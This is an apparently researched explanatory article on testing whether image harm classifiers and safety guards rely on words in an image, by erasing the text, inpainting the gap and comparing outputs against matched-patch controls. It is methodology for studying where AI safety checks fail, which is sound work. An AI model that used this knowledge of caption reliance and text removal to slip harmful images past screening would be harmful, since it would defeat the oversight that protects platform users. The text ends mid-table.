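# Removing the words from images to test whether harm classifiers rely on text or on visual content

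## Harmful images that contain words, and why an image-only test is not free of text

Many harmful images online, such as captioned memes, screenshots of posts and photographs of placards, contain words. Platforms and AI developers screen these images with harm classifiers, which are models that label an image, or an image with accompanying text, as harmful or benign under a stated policy. A correct label on a captioned image does not show whether the classifier relied on the picture, the words or both. A classifier that relies on captions may miss the same picture when someone reposts it without one, and it may flag a harmless picture that contains an alarming word. One way to check what a classifier relies on is to erase the words, fill in the erased areas, and run the classifier again on the altered copy.

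### What a harm classifier takes in and puts out

Some harm classifiers are detectors trained on a single labelled dataset. Others are general vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. An operator uses one by asking it about each image. A third kind, the safety guard, is a model trained to screen the inputs or outputs of other AI systems.

Google's guard *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) takes one image, one written policy (for example, that the image shall not depict shocking or gratuitous violence) and the question whether the image violates that policy. Its answer starts with "Yes" or "No". The software also computes a score between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, this is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The operator chooses the threshold above which an image counts as harmful. Newer guards accept more input. *SingGuard*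 (2026) describes a family of models from Ant Group that accept a list of rules, one or more images, a user's question and an assistant's reply, and return "safe" or "unsafe" and the rule that the content breaks.

An image can break a policy in three ways. Suppose a policy forbids insults to groups of people and encouragement of dangerous acts.

- **Harm by picture:** a cartoon shows a beaming child pushing a fork into a wall socket. It needs no caption.
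- **Harm by words:** a photograph of a teapot has "Never trust a left-handed person" printed across it. Any other photograph would do as well.
- **Harm by combination:** a photograph of a bleach bottle has the caption "Thirsty? Help yourself." The bottle is harmless and so is the caption, but the two together are not.

Research on hateful memes makes the same distinction in different terms. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls hate unimodal when the image or the text is hateful by itself, and multimodal when only the combination is hateful.

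*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) made famous the case in which a picture and its caption are harmful only in combination. It gives the example of the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The researchers built the Hateful Memes dataset of 10,000 memes by setting captions over licensed stock photographs. Where they could, they paired hateful memes with "benign confounders", near-copies in which a minimal change to the picture or caption makes the meme harmless. In the skunk example, the picture could be changed to roses, or the caption could say that skunks have a particular smell. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful by combination, 10% are hateful through one part alone, 40% are confounders (half with a new picture, half with a new caption) and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. When only one part was hateful, it was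 almost always the words.

The confounders were meant to make a model fail if it used only the image or only the caption. A skunk meme and its harmless version with a new caption have the same photograph, so a classifier that doesn't use the caption has to give both the same label and get one of them wrong.

### Two routes for the words

In-image text means words that are part of the image's pixels. It may be overlaid text, which someone typed over the picture, or scene text, which was part of the scene photographed, such as words on a street sign or a T-shirt. Text outside the image, such as a comment beneath a post, is not in-image text.

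Text in an image can reach a classifier by two routes. In the first, the classifier receives the image with its words intact and extracts what it can from the letter shapes. In the second, optical character recognition (OCR) software transcribes the words, and the classifier receives the transcript as a separate input. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) uses the second route, running PaddleOCR on each meme and joining the result to the text of the original post. Hateful Memes already includes transcripts, because the tool that Kiela and colleagues used to build the memes recorded each caption.

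Most systems that use a transcript of the words in an image also leave those words in the image, so the classifier receives them twice.

A classifier can get a meme's words from a transcript or from the image itself, and the transcript is the less reliable source. In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) took models trained on Hateful Memes and replaced the clean captions with OCR output. For a text-only model, the F1 score (which combines the share of hateful memes a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right) fell from 0.408 to 0.320 on the same memes. The best classifier in their comparison received no transcript. It scored 0.556 on Hateful Memes and 0.569 on memes collected from Pinterest, although the Pinterest labels were rough because they were based on search terms. About 15% of the Pinterest memes consisted only of text, so even an "image-only" classifier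 was given images of writing.

Papers on multimodal classifiers usually report a text-only baseline, which gets the transcript, and an image-only baseline, which gets the image. The term "image-only" can mislead, because researchers usually create that baseline by dropping the transcript and leaving the image unchanged, including any words in it. This matters if the content of those words affects the image model's output.

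Different papers have used the same input, a meme with its caption in the pixels and no transcript, to test vision and to test language. *Language Is Not All You Need* (2023), which introduced the vision-language model KOSMOS-1, used Hateful Memes without transcripts to measure "OCR-free language understanding". It contrasted this with an earlier model, Flamingo, whose prompt included the OCR text.

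### What CLIP's image encoder scored on its own

In 2020, the loose label "image-only" caused few problems, because image-recognition networks of that generation responded to the presence of lettering but could read little of it. Kiela and colleagues tested an image-only baseline built on a conventional network of this kind, and it reached 52.7% accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%. A text-only model reached 62.8%.

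CLIP is a family of models, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), that were trained to match images with captions. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, a text encoder does the same for a caption, and training brings the two lists closer together when the image and caption match. Many harm classifiers use CLIP's image encoder, often frozen, with a small trained classifier on top.

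The original CLIP paper grouped Hateful Memes with optical character recognition tasks. A simple linear classifier using CLIP's image features scored an AUROC of 77.3 on the dataset's development set. (AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 50.) The best of 56 other image models scored 58.6. The leading system at the time scored only 0.7 points higher than CLIP, even though it also had a transcript of the text. A second experiment tested reading more directly, because its images contained only text. The researchers rendered sentences of known sentiment as images, and a linear classifier on CLIP's image features distinguished positive from negative with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for the best of the other models.

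Burbi, Baldrati and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP's image and text encoders in *Mapping Memes to Words for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification*. They used the same version of CLIP throughout and tested on the 2,000 memes in the Hateful Memes "unseen" test set and on HarMeme, a collection of real memes about COVID-19.

| What the classifier used | Hateful Memes, accuracy (%) | Hateful Memes, AUROC | HarMeme, accuracy (%) | HarMeme, AUROC |
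|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder only | 63.50 | 63.43 | 79.38 | 87.00 |
| Image encoder only | 74.65 | 81.35 | 83.90 | 91.59 |
| Sum of both | 76.80 | 82.92 | 81.92 | 91.62 |

On Hateful Memes, the image encoder beat the text encoder by 11 points of accuracy and 18 of AUROC, although the dataset's makers had tried to prevent either the picture or the caption from being enough to identify hatefulness. Burbi and colleagues attribute the gap to the image encoder capturing the meaning of the overlaid text as well as that of the picture. On their account, the "image-only" row reflects both picture and words, so it doesn't show that pictures reveal hatefulness better than captions do.

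The last row of the table fits this reading. Adding the text encoder raised AUROC by 1.6 points on Hateful Memes and by almost nothing on HarMeme. If the image encoder had captured nothing from the captions, the gain should have been much larger on memes that are hateful only when image and text are combined. However, plain addition is a crude way to merge two sources, and the more elaborate method that Burbi and colleagues proposed reached 85.51 on Hateful Memes.

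Burbi and colleagues suggested the overlaid text as an explanation but did not erase it to check, so it is unclear how much of the 81.35 came from the words. Some of it may have come from CLIP being better than the networks of 2020 at recognising what a picture shows, or from statistical biases in the dataset. Kirk and colleagues point out that the winning entry in the original competition exploited one such bias, left over from the way the memes were made.

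The figures are for an encoder from 2021, and later work has looked much more closely at what CLIP does with words, but such tests are still called image-only. *SingGuard* includes an "image safety" comparison that, by its own description, strips all textual context and tests for visual harm from the pixels alone. One of the comparison's six datasets is Hateful Memes, which the paper says requires a model to combine the OCR text with the visual context. The test removes the text around the image but leaves the captions in it, and the guards and general models score F1 values between 0.65 and 0.88 on this dataset.

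One of those guards is ShieldGemma 2, at 0.82. Its developers state that harm from the combination of a picture and overlaid text is outside the detector's scope. This warns users about the limit, but the model still receives any words that appear in an image.

A classifier designed to limit the influence of captions can still receive their text through the image. The meme classifier in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) locates the text regions and discards the image patches that text dominates, but only in the branch that handles local detail. The branch that summarises the whole image uses CLIP's feature for the unaltered meme. The phrase "missing text" can also refer only to a classifier's separate text input, as it does in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026). If that input is missing because OCR worked badly, for instance,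 the caption is still in the image.

### The horse and the source tag

If dropping the transcript leaves words in the image, the remaining option is to remove them from the pixels. The precedent for this comes from object recognition rather than harm classification.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the label is about, so it fails when the data change. An older name for relying on a shortcut is Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that appeared to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' faces, and could not answer when he could not see them.

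*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which a model has to recognise 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns of edges across the image. Their average precision on horses was nearly equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%. The paper then used heatmaps to show how much each region of an image contributed to the decision. The heatmaps highlighted the horse for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner that named the source of the photograph.

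The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the horse pictures very often had such a watermark (*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found it on about a fifth of them (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). The benchmark had been in use for almost a decade without anyone noticing.

Lapuschkin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag made practically no difference to the neural network. These demonstrations on example images do not give a failure rate, but together they are convincing. The failure after removal might have come from clumsy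 editing, but the car shows that the tag could produce the label without a horse in the picture.

Captions are harder to judge than source tags for two reasons. First, a photographer's tag has nothing to do with whether an animal is a horse, but the words on a meme may be what the policy forbids, in which case the classifier should use them. Second, a harm classifier may respond to the presence of a caption or to its typeface, and barely to its meaning, just as the Fisher vector classifier responded to a familiar pattern of strokes in a familiar corner without being able to read it. Erasing the caption removes all three cues at once.

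Editing has become much easier since then because pretrained models can now inpaint automatically, filling a masked region of an image with content that plausibly fits its surroundings. *Beyond Meme Templates* (2025), a study of how to match related memes, used an inpainting model called DeepFill, which generates pixels for the masked area that differ as little as possible from what surrounds it. *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026) used inpainting to test vision-language models on the related task of recognising figurative meaning in memes. The researchers found the words with PaddleOCR, filled the gaps with an inpainting model called LaMa, and ran the vision-language models on the memes with and without their text.

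The test compares a harm classifier's output on an image that contains words with its output on a copy in which the words have been erased and the gap filled. The classifier and the policy stay the same. If the output changes even though the picture is just as harmful or harmless without the words, and similar erasures elsewhere in the picture do not change it, the classifier was relying on the words.

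## Finding the words and filling the gap

A text-free copy should match the original image except for the missing words. If some letters survive, the classifier may still use them, and the test will understate its reliance on text. If the fill erases or adds something besides text, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the words. Several choices in making the copy reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

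### The procedure

This procedure combines steps from several published text-removal pipelines.

1. Detect the text. The original image goes into a text detector, which returns a box or polygon around each word or line that it finds.
2. Turn the boxes into a mask. The mask is a black-and-white image of the same size as the original, with white wherever pixels need replacing. Some pipelines make each whole box white. Others first run a segmentation model that trims the box to the strokes of the letters.
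3. Widen the mask. The software extends every white area by a few pixels, an operation called dilation, to catch outlines, glows and drop shadows. The result is a slightly larger mask.
4. Fill the gap. The original and the widened mask go into a fill method, which returns a complete image. Outside the mask, this image should match the original pixel for pixel. Some fill methods redraw everything, in which case the tester should copy only the masked areas back into the original.
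5. Run OCR on the result. The filled image goes in, and a list of any remaining words and their positions comes out. It is better to use a different OCR program from the one in step 1, because a program that missed a word once will probably miss it again.
6. Repeat, or edit by hand. Remaining words go back to step 2 as new boxes. If some are still there after a few rounds, a person erases them in an image editor, or drops the image from the test and records that.
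7. Have people check a sample. Reviewers compare originals with copies and note whether they can still read any text and whether anything else has changed. This gives two error rates, which belong in the published results.

The tester should also save the final mask, because some control copies need gaps of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture.

### How often detectors miss text

Detector benchmarks usually measure how closely the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. For text removal, finding all the text matters more than close overlap, because a single remaining slur can trigger a classifier.

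In *TIQA*, Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) compared three open-source text detectors at their default settings: PP-OCRv5 (the detection part of PaddleOCR), EasyOCR and RapidOCR. They needed a detector to collect samples of lettering from AI-generated images. The test set had 1,200 images, 100 from each of 12 image generators. An annotator looked at each image with the detector's boxes drawn on it and recorded whether the detector had missed any region that might contain text.

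PP-OCRv5 missed no text in 98% of the AI-generated images, EasyOCR in 94% and RapidOCR in 89%. At those rates, a first pass over 1,000 memes would leave text in about 20, 60 or 110 of them, respectively. The rates for memes may differ, because AI-generated images have distinctive malformed lettering and memes have their own fonts and layouts. The ranking is still a reasonable basis for choosing a detector, and even the best rate is low enough to justify a second OCR pass.

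The comparison ignored false alarms, which Koltsov and colleagues could discard later. In text removal, a false alarm erases part of the picture. They report that PP-OCRv5 sometimes boxes areas without text, and they dropped any box whose contents the recognition software read with a confidence below 0.2. The same filter could protect the picture here, but it might leave scrawled or distorted words in place. They also dropped boxes less than 20 pixels high. That rule would be a mistake in text removal because it would leave small print in the image.

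### How wide to make the mask

Nakada and Kubota (2025), in *What Shape Is Optimal for Masks in Text Removal?*, found that text removal works badly when masks cover the letters as tightly as possible, even though tight masks protect the picture around them. They varied the size, roundness and grouping of the masks on 95 document images with dense text, then compared the filled images with versions cleaned using editing tools. They scored the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features that an image-recognition network computes from them. A lower FID means a closer match.

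With one slightly rounded mask per character, the score improved from 104 to 41 when the masks were made 1.25 times as wide and as tall as the detected boxes. The best setting in the search was a plain rectangle around each character, enlarged 1.37 times in each direction, which nearly doubles its area. Enlarging the masks more than about 1.45 times worsened the scores, and masks that covered whole paragraphs did much worse. Poorly chosen masks left fragments of letters and brick-like marks on the background.

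Nakada and Kubota acknowledge that FID is unreliable on so few images, though they checked by eye that better scores went with fewer leftover characters. Their images also had far more text, in far smaller letters, than a typical meme. For both reasons, 1.37 is only a starting point.

An older experiment also supports using wider masks. In *Scene Text Eraser*, Nakamura, Zhu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to erase text from photographs without a mask at inference. They made its training examples by masking the letter strokes, widening the masks by zero, one or three rounds, and filling them in. A text detector found 83% of the text regions in the original test photographs. After erasure, it found 22% with no widening, 14% with one round and 8% with three.

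Even a widened mask can miss a soft shadow. *OSOR* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in removing objects from photographs, where masks often cover the object but not its shadow or reflection. Its model predicts a second, soft-edged map of what else needs to change. For captions with a glow or drop shadow, a similar model could avoid the need to guess how many pixels to add to the mask.

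A wide mask does more damage when something important lies next to the letters. The hateful-meme rewriting system in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* finds lines of text with a detector called GroundingDINO, then uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to trace the lettering inside each box, because filling whole boxes might remove other objects. Nakada and Kubota got worse scores with masks based on letter strokes than with enlarged character boxes, partly because their stroke-finding model failed on small characters. Enlarged boxes are a sensible default, but traced strokes are a better fit for large letters that cross a face or an object relevant to the policy.

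### What to put in the gap

The simplest fill is a flat colour. It removes the letters completely, but on a photograph it leaves a conspicuous rectangle that shows where the caption was. On a plain background, such as a white caption bar, the best fill is the background colour.

Blurring is less dependable. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, only works on text of certain shapes and stroke widths. A blur strong enough to hide small print can leave a large headline readable.

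Meme researchers usually use LaMa, the inpainting model that Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues introduced in *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* (2021). It takes four input channels, which are the red, green and blue values of the image with the masked pixels blanked out, and the mask itself, and returns a filled image in a single pass.

An ordinary image network applies small filters, often three pixels by three, and needs many layers to combine information from the whole image. In the middle of a wide gap, the early filters cover only missing pixels, so they get no information from the surrounding image. LaMa sends part of its data through a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The strength of each wave depends on every pixel, so a filter applied to the waves uses information from the whole image. The model then converts the result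 back into pixels and merges it with the output of ordinary filters. This works especially well for repeating structures such as bricks, windows and fences.

Suvorov and colleagues trained LaMa on photographs partly covered by wide random strokes and rectangles. A gap has many plausible fills, and a model that has to match the hidden pixels exactly tends to produce a blurred average of them. They therefore compared the fill with the original using features from a network trained to outline objects. They also trained another network to distinguish filled patches from real ones, and adjusted LaMa to make that harder. On wide gaps in photographs of places, LaMa's FID was 2.21, against 5.20 for the earlier model DeepFill v2.

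LaMa is also fast because it has only 27 million parameters. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses LaMa for its speed, since the paper's method needs about 1,000 altered versions of an image to explain one classifier decision. The paper notes that diffusion models give better-looking results. A text-removal test with several control copies of every image also needs fast fills.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps to produce an image that fits the surroundings and, in most such models, a written prompt. The result is usually sharper than LaMa's. However, the model is trained to complete pictures plausibly, and the most plausible completion may include something that was never there. *EraseLoRA* (2025) notes that diffusion models adapted for inpainting tend to add new objects instead of preserving the original scene. Lettering is a particular risk because placards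 and shop signs are rarely blank, so a plausible fill may well include writing. This is another reason to run OCR on the filled image.

General image generators can also erase text on request, but they may alter the rest of the picture. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image on 100 design templates, each with a mask and an instruction to remove the text and rebuild the background. GPT-Image-1.5 removed 95.3% of the text and Gemini 94.5%, but GPT-Image-1.5's output differed much more from the true background. Both models also removed or recoloured non-text parts of the design outside the mask, and GPT-Image-1.5 shifted background colours there. Copying only the masked areas of the output into the original image prevents changes outside the mask, but not invented content inside it.

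Models built for removal avoid some of these problems. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on about 280,000 before-and-after pairs in which an object disappears and the background remains. The model works in one step and processes a 1024 by 1024 pixel image in less than a second on a data-centre GPU.

LaMa is a good first choice for most images because it takes little compute and always gives the same fill for the same image and mask, whereas a diffusion fill depends on the random noise it starts from. Every fill leaves traces that a classifier might pick up, so careful researchers compare results across several fills.

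### How researchers measure removal

The standard benchmark for removing text from photographs is SCUT-EnsText, which the *EraseNet* paper introduced. It has 3,562 images from public collections of scene text, each with a text-free target. Annotators made the targets by erasing the text in Photoshop, since the same scenes could not be photographed without it. *Don't Forget Me* (2022) gives the usual split as 2,749 images for training and 813 for testing.

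Researchers score a method on this benchmark in two ways. To measure leftover text, they run a text detector on the erased image and count how much of the original text it still finds. A low detection rate is therefore good, as *Stroke-Based Scene Text Erasing Using Synthetic Data for Training* (2021) explains. To measure the fill, they compare the erased image with the target. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

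PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255) − 10 log₁₀(MSE)

Here 255 is the largest value a pixel can have, and MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two images. A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means the two images are more alike. Another measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares patterns of brightness and contrast and reaches 100% for identical images.

By the first measure, scene text removal is close to solved. In the results collected by *Visual Text Processing* (2025), the detector's F1 score on erased SCUT-EnsText images was 8.5 out of 100 for EraseNet and 0.77 for a later method, ViTEraser. However, the score depends on the detector, which may miss faint remains of letters that could still affect a classifier.

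A vision-language model can also judge how well the text was removed. *Visual Text Processing* showed GPT-4o the erased image and the target, and asked it to score picture quality and the absence of visible text. GPT-4o ranked four removal methods in the same order as ten human raters did.

SCUT-EnsText is a poor guide to memes, partly because editing its photographs changed more than the letters. Zdenek, Shimoda and Yamaguchi (2025), in *OTR*, compared the originals with the edited targets outside the letter strokes, where the two should be identical, and found that about 8% of the pixels differed noticeably. A method that restored the scene perfectly would therefore lose points.

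The more serious reason is where the text appears. Sign makers put words on plain surfaces so that people can read them, and a fill only has to continue the paint or the wall. Captions, headlines and advertising slogans can lie across a person, a plate of food or the boundary between two objects, and the fill then has to reconstruct the parts of the person or objects that the text covered.

Zdenek and colleagues built their dataset, Overlay Text Removal (OTR), by adding text to images that had none. They used a detector to discard images with text, asked a small vision-language model to write a headline or slogan for each remaining image, and placed it over chosen regions in one of about 200 fonts. The original image is then an exact target for text removal. The words lie on surfaces such as sky, grass and road in the 5,538 test images of OTR-easy, and on people, animals, food, vehicles and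 other objects in the 9,055 of OTR-hard.

The table gives scores for two methods built to remove scene text and three general inpainting models. For the inpainting models, Zdenek and colleagues found the text with a detector called DBNet++ and traced its strokes with SAM. The LIQE model rates how good an image looks without comparing it with a target image. Higher is better in every column. The SCUT-EnsText scores come from *Visual Text Processing*, which did not include the inpainting models.

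| Method | SCUT-EnsText, PSNR | SCUT-EnsText, SSIM (%) | OTR-hard, PSNR | OTR-hard, SSIM (%) | OTR-hard, LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseNet | 32.30 | 95.42 | 26.24 | 93.66 | 3.47 |
| ViTEraser | 37.11 | 97.61 | 29.56 | 95.51 | 3.45 |
| LaMa | – | – | 31.76 | 95.74 | 3.71 |
| FLUX.1 Fill (diffusion) | – | – | 31.18 | 95.42 | 3.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (diffusion) | – | – | 30.02 | 94.56 | 3.79 |

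The specialised methods score 6 to 8 decibels lower on OTR-hard than on SCUT-EnsText. The two sets differ in more than the position of the text, so the drop is only a rough measure of difficulty. Within OTR-hard, the general inpainting models beat the specialised ones on PSNR and LIQE. LaMa's fills are closest to the true picture, but the diffusion models' fills look slightly better.

For a test of harm classifiers, a fill's closeness to the true picture matters more than its looks, because an attractive fill may contain an object that changes what the picture means. PSNR measures this closeness only roughly. It penalises a convincing patch of fur whose hairs lie differently from the original's, and Zdenek and colleagues show examples in which the better-looking fill gets the lower score. Their OTR comparison also gives no figures for leftover text, so the tester has to measure separately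 how often a method's copies still contain readable words.

### Images that cause trouble

Text detectors can miss all the text in a low-resolution image. *FETNet* (2023) resized images to 512 by 512 pixels before running the detector CRAFT, which cannot find text in very small images. Memes that have been screenshotted several times often need resizing too. The tester can enlarge them for detection, then shrink the mask to match the original.

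Text is harder to detect when it is handwritten or when the photographed page is folded or creased, which matters for pictures of placards and notes. *FETNet* reports doing better than rival removal methods on cursive text and small numbers, which suggests that removal often leaves these behind. Stroke-based masks suit handwriting when the writing is large enough to trace.

Stylised lettering can make the detector, the mask or both fail. The video benchmark in *DeOverlay* (2026) includes vertical text, moving text, watermarks and artistic titles with outlines or glow, all of which also occur in memes. For curved text, a polygon that follows the curve covers much less of the picture than a rectangle. A vision-language model used as a checker can also miss curved text. In *Graphic-Design-Bench*, some models detected about 90% of curved text elements and others detected none, so a tester should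 try the checker on known examples first.

Text over faces is the most troublesome case for harm classification. The fill is a guess at what the letters covered, and a slightly different mouth can turn a sneer into a smile. That may change the correct label if the policy concerns mockery. Narrow masks help. Reviewers should check every such image instead of a sample, and some images will have to be left out.

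The text in caption bars, the plain strips above or below many memes, is easy to cover with the bar's own colour. The empty bar still shows that the image was a meme, and a classifier may respond to that. Cropping the bar removes this cue but alters the image more than keeping the empty bar does, because it changes the image's proportions and therefore how the classifier's software resizes or crops it.

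### Numerals, logos and emblems

A detector treats anything that looks like writing as text, which doesn't always suit the test. The tester should write down what counts as text before seeing any classifier outputs. Otherwise they may be tempted to settle doubtful cases in whichever way gives the clearer result.

Numerals in captions should usually be erased. The number 88, for example, is a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler" (H is the eighth letter of the alphabet), and a classifier must read it to use it. But erasing numerals that are part of an object, such as those on a clock face, damages the object without removing a message.

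Emblems should stay in the image when the words are removed. A swastika, for example, contains no letters, and people recognise it by its shape. Erasing it would remove harmful visual content, and the test would then wrongly count the classifier's response to it as reliance on words.

Logos and letter-based symbols fall between text and visual content. The twin lightning bolts of the SS are runes, which are letters, but almost everyone who recognises them sees them as an emblem. A company's logo may be its name in a distinctive typeface. For such images, the tester can make two copies, one with the symbol and one without, and report the classifier's output for both. If the outputs differ, the result depends on whether the symbol counts as text, and it should not be treated as clear evidence that the classifier relies on either text or visual content.

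### Text removal as preprocessing

Some meme classifiers routinely erase the text from every image during preprocessing. *VL-BERT+* (Aggarwal, Liman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that won its part of a research competition by identifying which groups a hateful meme attacks. The team used EasyOCR to black out the words and an inpainting tool to fill the gaps, because embedded text may add noise to the image features. The classifier received the words separately, as a transcript. *A Context-aware Attention and Graph Neural Network-based Multimodal Framework for Misogyny Detection* (Rehman, Zahoor and colleagues, 2025) masks and inpaints the text for the same purpose before computing image features with CLIP and an object detector.

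These systems use the same tools as the text-removal test, but their developers train the classifier on cleaned pictures and still give it the words through its text input. Good accuracy after such cleaning therefore doesn't show that the classifier can do without the words. It doesn't show that cleaning helped either, unless the developers also trained a version on uncleaned images. The comparisons in *VL-BERT+* vary the training data and the extra information about each meme, but not the cleaning.

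The text-removal test leaves the trained classifier unchanged. Some classifiers also receive the words through a separate text input. If the system produces that text with its own OCR, erasing the words from the image also empties the transcript. If the transcript comes with the dataset, as it does in Hateful Memes, the tester has to delete it too, or the classifier will still receive every word.

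## Separating the loss of words from damage to the picture

Suppose a harm classifier flags 90% of a set of harmful images, but only 65% of the same images with their words erased. The loss of the words may explain the drop, but erasing them also changed the pictures. The drop has at least four rival explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Rival explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
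| Erased objects | The mask also covered the handle of a knife next to the caption | Matched-patch copies, with erasures of the same size and shape where there is no text |
| Fill artefacts | The fill left a smear or added an object | Several fill methods |
| Unfamiliar image type | The classifier learned from captioned memes and has rarely received a picture without a caption | Images that never had text |
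| Loss of the meme layout | The classifier responded to a band of white capitals, whatever they spelled | Neutral or scrambled text in the same place and font |

### Matched-patch copies

To make a matched-patch copy, the tester takes the mask saved from the text-free copy, moves its white regions to parts of the picture without text, and fills them by the same method. This copy keeps the words but loses as much picture area as the text-free copy did. A single placement may cover the main subject, so averaging the scores from several copies with different placements is better.

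This control matters because removing parts of an image that should be irrelevant can change a classifier's answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, blacking out patches pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches most likely to contain a tumour. This effect is called missingness bias, and its severity depends strongly on how much of the image is missing.

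If erasing part of an image pushes a harm classifier towards "benign", the classifier will flag fewer harmful images, and the result will look just like reliance on words. The tester should therefore make matched-patch copies of benign images too. If the classifier also raises fewer false alarms on those copies than on the originals, the editing itself pushes it towards "benign".

Black patches disrupt an image more than a good fill does, and they affect some classifiers more than others. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compared a ResNet, a conventional image network, with a vision transformer, which divides the image into a grid of small squares. With a quarter of the image blacked out, the ResNet's predictions had little to do with the image and drifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". The vision transformer's predictions sometimes changed too, but they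 still related to the original image. A tester therefore can't measure the damage on one classifier and assume it is the same for another.

### The net effect of the words

The net effect of the words is what remains of the fall after allowing for the damage done by editing:

net effect = score on matched-patch copies − score on text-free copies

Suppose a set of images are harmful because of their pictures, so "harmful" is still the right label without the words. The classifier's recall, the share of these harmful images it flags, is 90% on the originals, 86% on the matched-patch copies and 65% on the text-free copies. Recall falls by 25 points from the originals to the text-free copies. It also falls by 4 points on the matched-patch copies, which still have their words, so the net effect of removing the words is 86 − 65 = 21 points. The tester still needs a significance test to judge whether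 chance could have produced a difference that large.

The formula assumes that both edits do equal damage to the picture. Let W be the number of points lost because the words are gone, Dₜ the points lost to picture damage from erasing the text, and Dₚ the points lost to picture damage from erasing the patches. Then:

- matched-patch score = original score − Dₚ
- text-free score = original score − Dₜ − W
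- net effect = W + (Dₜ − Dₚ)

The net effect equals W only if Dₜ and Dₚ are the same. Suppose the captions run across faces, and erasing them causes a 10-point loss from picture damage alone, while patches in the background cause a 4-point loss. The net effect is still 21 points, but the words account for only 15 of them. The formula can also underestimate the effect of the words, for example with scene text on plain walls. If erasing that text causes only a 1-point loss from picture damage, while the patches land on people and cause a 4-point loss, the words account for 24 points, 3 more than the formula gives.

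Placing the patches on similar content reduces this error. If a caption covers part of a person, the patch should too. This is impossible when the picture has only one face and the caption is on it, or when text covers so much of the image that the patches don't fit anywhere else. Such images belong in a separate group or outside the test.

The masks for the text and the patches also need the same form. *Don't Forget Me* points out that a general inpainting model given a whole box as its mask loses everything inside it, including the background visible between the letters. A mask that follows the strokes preserves that background, so using a stroke mask for the text and solid boxes for the patches would do unequal damage. Removal models that locate text themselves and accept no mask can't make matched-patch copies.

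The assumption can also fail in a less obvious way. A matched-patch copy still contains the words, so a classifier that can use either source may get the label right from the caption when the picture is damaged. Without the caption, the same damage may cause many more errors. To check this, the tester can erase the patches from the text-free copies too. In the example, if recall then falls from 65% to about 61%, erasing the patches lowers recall by the same amount with and without the words. If it falls to 50%, picture damage matters more once the words are gone, and some of the 21 points may be due to damage.

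Lin, He and colleagues (2023) used a similar control on CLIP in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They studied web images and their captions, which often repeat words that appear in the image. They erased the in-image text and measured the change in the CLIP score, which is the similarity CLIP computes between an image and its caption. For the control, they erased regions shaped like the text in other images. The mean score was 0.3358 on the originals, 0.3260 on the controls and 0.2974 on the text-free copies. Erasing the text therefore lowered the score by 0.0384, of which 0.0286, or about three quarters, remains after subtracting the fall in the controls.

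This control is only approximate, because the borrowed masks did not match the size of each image's own text and some may have covered words. Covering words lowers the control score, which makes the net effect too small. Lin and colleagues also ran a version that erased only the words shared with the caption, with correspondingly smaller control masks. In that version, the control score was 0.3341, almost the same as on the original images, and the net effect was 0.0348.

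### Comparing fill methods

The text-free and matched-patch copies have the same kind of fill, so artefacts common to both should largely cancel out. Artefacts that occur mainly where the text was may not cancel, for example if a model tends to put new lettering on an emptied sign. Repeating the test with different fills helps to detect this problem. If the net effect is 21 points with LaMa and 20 with a diffusion model, artefacts specific to one model are unlikely to explain it, whereas effects of 21 and 6 points would show that the result depends on the fill.

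In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) compared three fills with a random-box control. They took everyday photographs containing text, such as on signs and screens, enlarged the boxes around the text by 10%, and filled them. The random boxes covered regions without text and matched the text boxes in number, area and proportions. They then looked for the main direction in which a vision-language model's internal activity differed between the originals and the edited copies, and tested how much worse the model read text when they removed such directions.

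| Edit | Share of the variation in internal differences along the main direction (%) | Change in text-reading accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
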